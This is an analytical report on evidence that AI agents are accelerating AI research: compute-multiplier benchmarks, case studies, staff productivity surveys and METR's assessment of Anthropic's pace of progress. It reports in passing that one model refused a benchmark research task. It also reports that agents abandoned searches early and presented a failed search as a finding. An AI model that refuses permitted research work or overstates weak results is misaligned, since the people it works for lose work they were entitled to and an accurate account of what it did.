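The agents in METR's speedrun test spent most of their money on experiments. An agent with better research taste would need fewer. Reaching the same result with half the experiments would in effect double its experimental compute, the input that limits the speedup in the CES formula. Research taste also includes choosing the problem and noticing when an approach has failed, and these skills are harder to measure.

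### Measuring taste in chip-hours

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from coding them. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results, and the tested model then decides what to try next. Because the tested model cannot run experiments itself, being good at coding gives it little advantage. Human experts worked through the same coding agent, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

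Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers in training, but they published another task that they did not use. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts text, averaged over the languages, so Zulu, with 12 million tokens, counts as much as Chinese, with 1.47 billion. A sensible first experiment gives each language the same share, which means repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. Later experiments might remove menus and spam, or test whether so much repetition helps.

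Each attempt could use 40 hours of chip time within five days, and thinking did not count towards the 40 hours. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per task.

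Their main measure is the compute multiplier. Suppose the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reaches in 20. Then

compute multiplier = 40 / 20 = 2

If the model finishes with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier would be 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios over attempts and tasks. They compare the oldest and newest models with the experts indirectly, through other models closer to those models' level.

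| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.24–1.11 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the expert level. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring the experts on the same seven hardly changes its result. An attempt cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert's attempt, which includes a salary of $119 an hour. The intervals are wide mainly because the models did far better on some tasks than on others.

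Under Redwood Research's formula, a multiplier of 2.3 on experimental compute would make algorithmic progress about 1.45 times as fast (2.3^0.45). This assumes that the result carries over to a leading company's experiments and that the company's researchers are as good as the best experts in the test. Any gain from having more and faster labour would be additional.

### Why do final scores improve more slowly?

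The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). Before that, it doubled every 14 months. Final scores, which ignore how much compute a model used, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant acceleration in them.

The likely explanation is that improvements get harder to find as an attempt goes on, so near the experts' level even a slightly better score takes many more hours of experiments. In the table, the experts needed about five of their 40 hours to match GPT-5's final score, which was roughly half of theirs, and about 19 hours to match GPT-5.5's, which was 84% of theirs. Going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 therefore raised the final score by less than 60% but increased the compute multiplier almost fourfold.

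The compute multiplier better predicts how much sooner a company would get results its own researchers would have reached anyway. The final score is a better measure of whether agents find things people would have missed, and on that measure Opus 5.5 was only 14% ahead. The three-month doubling time is also based on less than a year of releases.

### What could make the result too high or too low?

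TasteVal's tasks are tidier than a company's research, as scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and the experiments fit on one chip. To see how much the clear score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, so the models had to work out how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts could see their scores, and might also have done worse without them.

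The test may also understate the models' abilities in other ways. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to tune the software around the models, and the agents spent far less money than the experts. Opus 5 became about 1.4 times as efficient with compute when a modified set-up made it keep thinking while its experiments ran, for up to 200,000 tokens each time, although the uncertainty interval includes no gain.

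The trend could also be misleading. TasteVal does not test how well models choose problems, and that skill may be improving more slowly. On the other hand, AI companies run many experiments at once, and models may be improving faster at planning those than at planning one experiment after another. The companies also may not have started training their models specifically for research taste.

The models' gains came from tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions and found none with a newly invented component. But the experts didn't invent anything either. They combined published methods in 72% of their submissions, tuned a standard method in 20% and changed part of one in 8%. We therefore can't learn much from these tasks about whether agents could invent something like the Transformer.

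The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had a similar weakness in the speedrun.

### Two research questions without a score

In July 2026, a group led from Princeton University published a much less favourable result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The group gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

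One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that developers can control by adjusting the model's connection strengths. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records, becomes less accurate on new data. The detector had to work without access to the right answers and ignore harmless changes in the data.

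The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for chips, and full web access. They had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On the conference's six-point scale, the reviewers gave the personality paper a 2 ("reject") and the alarm paper a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in only for a bug in the scaffolding. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled the original researchers' first hypotheses.

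The trouble began when early results were disappointing. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but it stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Its reviewer called this "proof by example", since a few failed attempts cannot show that nothing would work. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

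Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and those reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not reconsider the approach. They also spent less than half of their model budget, lost track of instructions they had acknowledged, and exceeded the conference's page limit. They did not fake or hide results, and they abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

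### How far do the two case studies reach?

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had six days for questions that had taken people months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left money unspent and the reviewers objected more to the choice of experiments and data than to the amount. The instructions may have caused part of the failure, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had found no answer. This may have encouraged them to present a failed search as a discovery.

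Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm study with a different agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. It improved on the first agent by finding a real dataset to work with, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. This time the agent spent too fast, using up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

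Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and their reading of the logs. They recruited collaborators with other views, some of whom think the agents failed because they got locked into an early conclusion rather than because they lacked creativity. Arvind Narayanan, one of the lead researchers, is "very open" to these limits shifting quickly, according to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

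### Models against researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, compares models with the company's own researchers on individual decisions. It draws on work sessions in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour that held up the work. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

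Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the company's researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

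How the models would do on ordinary decisions depends on how often researchers take detours. If x is the share of decisions that are detours, a model that wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest wins half overall when

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong about two thirds of the time before the model was the better choice on average. The calculation is rough because the 20% covers several models and some of the losing suggestions may have been nearly as good as the researcher's. Even if researchers go wrong much less often than this, a model can be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who can recognise a better idea.

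The rise from 51% to 64% on the same cases suggests that models were getting better at spotting a wrong turn, although the judge was a Claude model and may favour the way newer Claude models reason.

### Do these results conflict?

Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84, but in the case studies it produced two papers that the experts rejected. Because the same model took part in both, newer models cannot explain the gap. The difference probably lies in what the agent had to decide for itself. In TasteVal, it received a score after nearly every experiment and had to continue until the budget ran out. This prevented one of the main failures in the case studies, which was stopping early with a weak result. In the case studies, the agent had to decide what would count as an answer, whether the evidence was strong enough, and when to start again.

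A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 supports this explanation. Its agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. According to Anthropic, two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so even this success depended partly on the measure people had set.

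Agents do less well at judging which projects are worth starting. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Opus 5 did little better than guessing, although it had a multiplier of 1.29 in TasteVal. The researchers' verdicts are opinions, and nobody carried out the projects to see which would succeed.

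The same division appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested models on political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better research questions.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment from November 2026, in which agents chose their own questions within broad themes. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents at 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, most of them about small language models. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity and lower for novelty and significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared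 with 20% of the agents' studies. Even at that lower rate, agents could contribute many new ideas, because they can write many more papers than people can.

### How much of AI progress needs open-ended research?

Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, as researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, so agents good at routine work could speed up most of the work in between. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They expect rapid gains on narrow goals such as efficiency, but they do not think that improving measurable scores will lead to explosive progress. They also say it is unclear whether AI progress requires the open-ended skills their agents lacked.

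Efficiency is a large part of what this report means by algorithmic progress, so agents could speed up research considerably without becoming good at open-ended research. Reaching and sustaining a twentyfold speedup would be harder. Suppose AI research needs a major new idea every five years to maintain its normal pace. At twenty times that pace, it would need one every three months. People could not supply them that quickly, so agents would have to find them, or progress would have to come from smaller improvements for much longer than it has in the past.

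Choosing research directions could limit the speedup even if no major ideas were needed. Anthropic suggests that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people kept doing that part at their usual speed, and no other work could proceed in the meantime, a twentyfold speedup would be possible only if setting directions was less than 5% of the work.

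## How much more do researchers get done with agents?

Even if people keep choosing the research directions, agents may help them do the rest of their work much faster. AI companies often estimate the gain by asking their staff. But when METR measured how long programmers' work took in a 2025 study, AI tools had slowed them down, even though the programmers believed the tools had sped them up.

### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

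METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

Because the choice was random, the slowdown can't be explained by developers using AI on harder tasks. But the sample was only 16 people, and Platformer notes that they mainly used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5, a model from well before today's agents. Kwa also attributes part of the result to inexperience with AI. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The misjudgement matters more, because most later estimates depend on people's impressions of their own work.

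METR ran a second trial in late 2025 and had trouble with the control group. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they would not work without it. If they withhold tasks they would hate to do by hand, the trial loses the tasks on which AI probably helps most and will underestimate the speedup. Developers had also begun to start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, which makes it hard to tell how long either took.

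METR believes the gains have grown, but it no longer trusts this design to measure them. Kwa treats the developers' refusal to work without AI as a sign that the gains were large, though they might also refuse because working with AI is more pleasant. Bowley doubts that anyone can still run a practical controlled experiment. METR's November pilot avoided the problem by comparing two AI models instead.

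### Doing more, or doing more that matters?

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in half a day that would have taken five days by hand. She spends the other four and a half days of the week on ordinary work at her ordinary pace. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken nine and a half days, so she can truthfully report being 1.9 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only half a day of her ordinary work, she has produced no more value than she would have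 in a week without AI.

The value questions are closer to what matters for AI progress, but they are hard to answer. In one, people estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated what fraction of last month's value they could have produced in that month without AI. Someone who answered "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably.

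METR looked closely at the seven people who estimated their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

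On one of the value questions, people also estimated their gain in other years, with medians of 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. Most of these technical workers were not at leading AI companies, where staff have reported much larger gains.

### From 2 times to 12 times at Anthropic

Anthropic has published several staff estimates, some of them in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models.

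| Period | Estimated gain | How Anthropic or METR collected it |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Median 2 times, average over 3 | Survey of fewer than 20 heavy users |
| March 2026 | Median 4 times | Staff survey |
| Mid-2026, with Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times | Staff self-reports |
| October 2026, with the best internal model | Average about 12 times | Informal polls on Slack, the workplace chat service, and interviews |

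The first estimate comes from *wunan's shortform*, a forum post quoting a system card. Wunan suspected that the numbers were inflated. METR gives the size of the early surveys and mentions a 130-person Slack poll in the system card for Mythos Preview, which came out in April. The Indian Express reports the October figure and says it was double the one for Mythos 5.

The 2 is a median and the 12 is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. In the first survey, the average was at least one and a half times the median. If the October answers were equally lopsided, a typical employee would have reported about 8 times.

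METR had criticised Anthropic's surveys before they produced such high numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic used a survey of its staff to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the survey provided little evidence of it, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that people judge such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

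METR also suspects that Anthropic's staff are thinking about speed when they answer, and may be estimating how long everything they now do, including the dashboards, would take by hand. In METR's own survey, the median reported speedup was 3 times, around the time Anthropic's staff reported 4 times. If so, Anthropic was only slightly ahead of other technical workers in the spring.

The surveys are still somewhat useful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR's conclusion that the surveys and about 15 interviews are consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, although they are "challenging to interpret". A doubling is much less than 12 times, and METR relied on other evidence for it.

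### What eight times as much code implies

Code output can be measured without relying on researchers' own estimates of their productivity. Kwa's simplest estimate for Anthropic is that eight times as much code gives an uplift of about 2.8, assuming researchers still spend half their time on code. He also considered the case where they don't, using the CES formula with code and all other work as the two inputs.

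If code and other work are strong complements, extra code is of little use without more thinking, planning and analysis to go with it. Researchers would then respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. Take a researcher who used to divide 100 hours equally between code and everything else, and set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.5. She now spends 17 hours on code and 83 on the rest. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, she has to write it about 23 times as fast. Her other work goes no faster, but she has 1.66 times as many hours for it. The formula gives

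output = 1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5/1.66) ≈ 2.75

So a researcher who codes 23 times as fast may get less than three times as much research done. Kwa repeated the calculation for other values of σ:

| σ | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Total uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

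The total hardly changes with σ, which helps because nobody knows its value. This is partly luck, because the eightfold rise in code is close to e², or about 7.4. A much larger or smaller rise would have left more uncertainty.

The eightfold rise in code is also evidence against the most severe bottleneck, σ = 0, where extra code is useless without an equal increase in other work. In that case, a researcher who went from spending half her time coding to spending none could only double her hours on other work, so she would have no reason to more than double her code. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because he doubts that Anthropic's contributors spend less than 17% of their time coding.

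AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway script more than changing a large training run. One version of Kwa's model assumes that before AI, researchers spent half their coding time on low-stakes code, which they can write 23 times as fast with AI, and half on high-stakes code, which they can write 2.8 times as fast. The total uplift is then about 2.5, which is also Kwa's final estimate.

The strongest objections are that the new code may be worth less than the old. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI as when they couldn't. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Code that people would never have bothered to write by hand could reduce the uplift further. If AI code were 1.5 times as long for the same purpose, and half of what it did were worthless,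 the real increase in code would be about 2.7-fold and the uplift, its square root, about 1.6. Anthropic's contributors also write code for products, which may do nothing for research.

Kwa replies that longer code cannot explain most of the growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and he has seen little sign that newer models write much wordier code. This answers the objection about length well but the objection about worthless code less well, because people may produce more worthless code as code gets easier to write.

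His estimate could also be too low, since it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made all other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. For the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, the square root of 5.8 gives 2.4. The staff's estimate was therefore more than 1.5 times the code-based estimate, even before correcting for longer or less useful code.

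### OpenAI's account of its own research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI supported the announcement with figures from its research organisation. Until June, its agents ran for fewer hours than its staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown considerably, so agents may not account for all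 of the increase.

Researchers also posted less often in the channel where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because agents could solve the problems. However, high-level planning accounted for only a tiny share of what agents wrote. Agents can sometimes finish several days' work, but people still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

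Agent activity is a poor measure of how much research gets done. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that "output" for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. The article gives this figure while discussing growth in agent use, so "output" probably means the amount of text that agents wrote. OpenAI does not claim that the typical employee does 124 times as much research.

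In a November update, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The median researcher's use reached $2,400 a day, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day costs $600,000, comparable to the pay of another well-paid employee.

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* notes that seemingly finished work can contain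 mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes her half an hour. If the agent fails, she has to do the whole task herself. At March's success rate of 23%, the task takes her 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours on average, barely less than three. At October's 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, which makes her 1.4 times as fast. At 79%, she would be about 2.7 times as fast. In practice, a failed attempt may leave useful partial work, or waste more time if she misses a mistake.

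### What would researchers give up to keep their agents?

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount in one question and 30% of its compute in another.

The first answer implies an uplift of roughly 1.7 times (100/60), since 60 people with agents would be as useful as 100 without them. That is closer to Kwa's estimate for Anthropic than to the 12 times its staff reported.

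The two answers together also give a rough estimate of the effect on research. Assume that progress is proportional to labour^a × compute^(1 − a), and that losing 40% of the people would hurt as much as losing 30% of the compute. Then

0.6^a = 0.7^(1 − a), so a ≈ 0.41

Compute's exponent is therefore 0.59. Compute also had a 59% share in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending, though the match is probably a coincidence. With these exponents, either loss would cut the pace of research by about 19%. Research with the agents would then be 1/0.81, or about 1.2, times as fast as research without them.

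These answers may understate what agents do. People may dislike saying they would give up colleagues, and they may have assumed they could fall back on older AI tools. But they could also have imagined losing only the least useful 40% of their team, in which case 1.7 is too high. A different internal poll suggests a larger gain. In that poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

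OpenAI also asked where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with all of the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed some of those for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One said that Codex had identified key insights, and another that his own idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. Measuring uplift in hours or lines of code would largely miss the value of a suggestion that makes a whole research direction work.

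### Do real tasks lag behind the benchmarks?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the author and technologist Ramez Naam argued that figures from inside AI companies contradict the benchmark trends. He estimated the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours by this standard in early 2026. On real work, he estimated about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

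Naam compared these lengths with those predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The predictions were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend, so the gap was widening.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, while an expert who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this but replies that ten is still much less than 33 or 41. Dividing by ten leaves gaps of about three and four times, which are serious but amount to less than a year of progress at the benchmark's recent pace of growth.

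The choice of 80% also affects how slow the growth appears. METR's curve for success and task length can be fitted to OpenAI's published rates, taking three and six hours as the middle of its two groups of tasks:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The October figure for 80% success is almost the same as Naam's 16 minutes, although he used more detailed data. At 50% success, however, the task length grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is only slightly slower than the 131-day doubling time METR found on its benchmark since 2023. The 80% figures are rough because the fit uses only two success rates for each month and these figures lie well below the range of those tasks' lengths.

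On this reading, agents are getting much better at long tasks but still fail a persistent share of short ones. They may fail at some kinds of work, such as writing code for running finished models, at almost any task length. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Success rates will understate the models' improvement if researchers now give agents harder work, and overstate it if researchers have learned not to give them work they do badly.

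Naam's evidence is stronger against the idea that agents can already do a company's research unattended than against large gains for researchers who supervise them. A researcher can benefit from an agent that fails half the time if she can quickly recognise a failure. But with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, a company can't safely chain together many unchecked steps. If a project needs ten such steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, all ten succeed only 11% of the time.

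### A faster researcher and a faster company

Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up individual researchers would overstate how much it speeds up research overall, because researchers share a fixed supply of chips. One researcher who becomes twice as fast can run twice as many experiments by using chips her colleagues leave idle, but if all of them become twice as fast, they have to wait for the same chips. Each might correctly report that AI would double their output if they alone had it, but the company's output would not double if everyone had it.

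Asking people how much more they get done also leaves out the experiments that could have run on some of the chips the agents use.

Redwood Research's formula, which leaves out the chips that agents use, gives the following multipliers if each uplift makes all of a company's researchers that many times as fast:

| Estimate | Uplift per person | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, value of work, March 2026 | 2 | 1.5 |
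| Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's staff, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

So even if Anthropic's staff were right about the 12-fold uplift, research would be only about four times as fast. If they were reporting speed rather than value, and speed overstates value by as much as it did in METR's survey, the uplift would be between 5.6 and 8, and research would be about three times as fast. For research to be 20 times as fast, the uplift would have to be about 230.

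Uplift per person is also best suited to a period in which people do the research and agents help them. Anthropic told METR that its research still speeds up mainly in this way, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Once agents do most of the work alone, a company could double its output per person by dismissing half of its researchers, without making any more progress.

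## Has AI progress itself sped up?

If agents are speeding up a company's research as a whole, its models should be improving faster than they used to. Anyone with the test scores can check this without relying on researchers' estimates of their own productivity. But no single benchmark covers enough years. GPT-4 would get almost nothing right on the tests that challenge current models, which get almost everything right on the tests from GPT-4's time.

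### How an index turns scores into a pace

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks to put models from different years on one scale. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the scores it has. It can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

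On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 88%, and one at 160 scores 98%. The second ten points of capability raise the score only about a quarter as much as the first ten. Once models get nearly everything right, a few badly written questions can shift the estimate of a model's capability by several points. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are getting close to this state.

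Researchers measure the pace of progress by plotting models' capabilities against their release dates and fitting a line. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, a capabilities index, called AECI. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted a graph of AECI scores and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. METR found that this was 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. As a rough guide to the size of a point, Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a rise of five ECI points went with a doubling of the task length that models could complete 80% of the time.

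The ratio between the two slopes depends heavily on the earlier one. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 20 points a year, and the earlier period had been a slow spell, the same recent growth would be a speedup of only 1.45 times. Release dates also affect the ratio. A company that used to hold finished models back for months and now releases them at once would seem to speed up even if its research did not.

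A benchmark needs answers that somebody can grade, so the index mostly covers well-specified tasks. If a company trains its models harder on such tasks, their scores on the index will rise faster than their general usefulness.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

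METR saw far more than outsiders normally do. Zvi reproduces its list, which includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas
- staff numbers, and which people the company credited with which advances
- code output and spending on agents
- the company's own forecasts and analyses.

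METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Three of those models were new. The Indian Express reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most of Anthropic's employees got access to it. This put the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones and avoided some of the distortion from release delays.

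METR found that AECI scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

The interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the design of the scale. Building an index requires assuming how task difficulty is distributed, and stretching the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster. When METR tried other reasonable assumptions, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

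Based on all of METR's evidence, most but not all of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely, because new ideas get harder to find and much of AI progress depends on growing compute.

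### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but believes other causes played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of those causes. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but the growth did not accelerate.

The timing gives some support to the idea that AI caused the speedup. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about recursive self-improvement, Rodriguez points out that the pace rose around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments were never run before because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that people now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.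 Brinsa reports that the company's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

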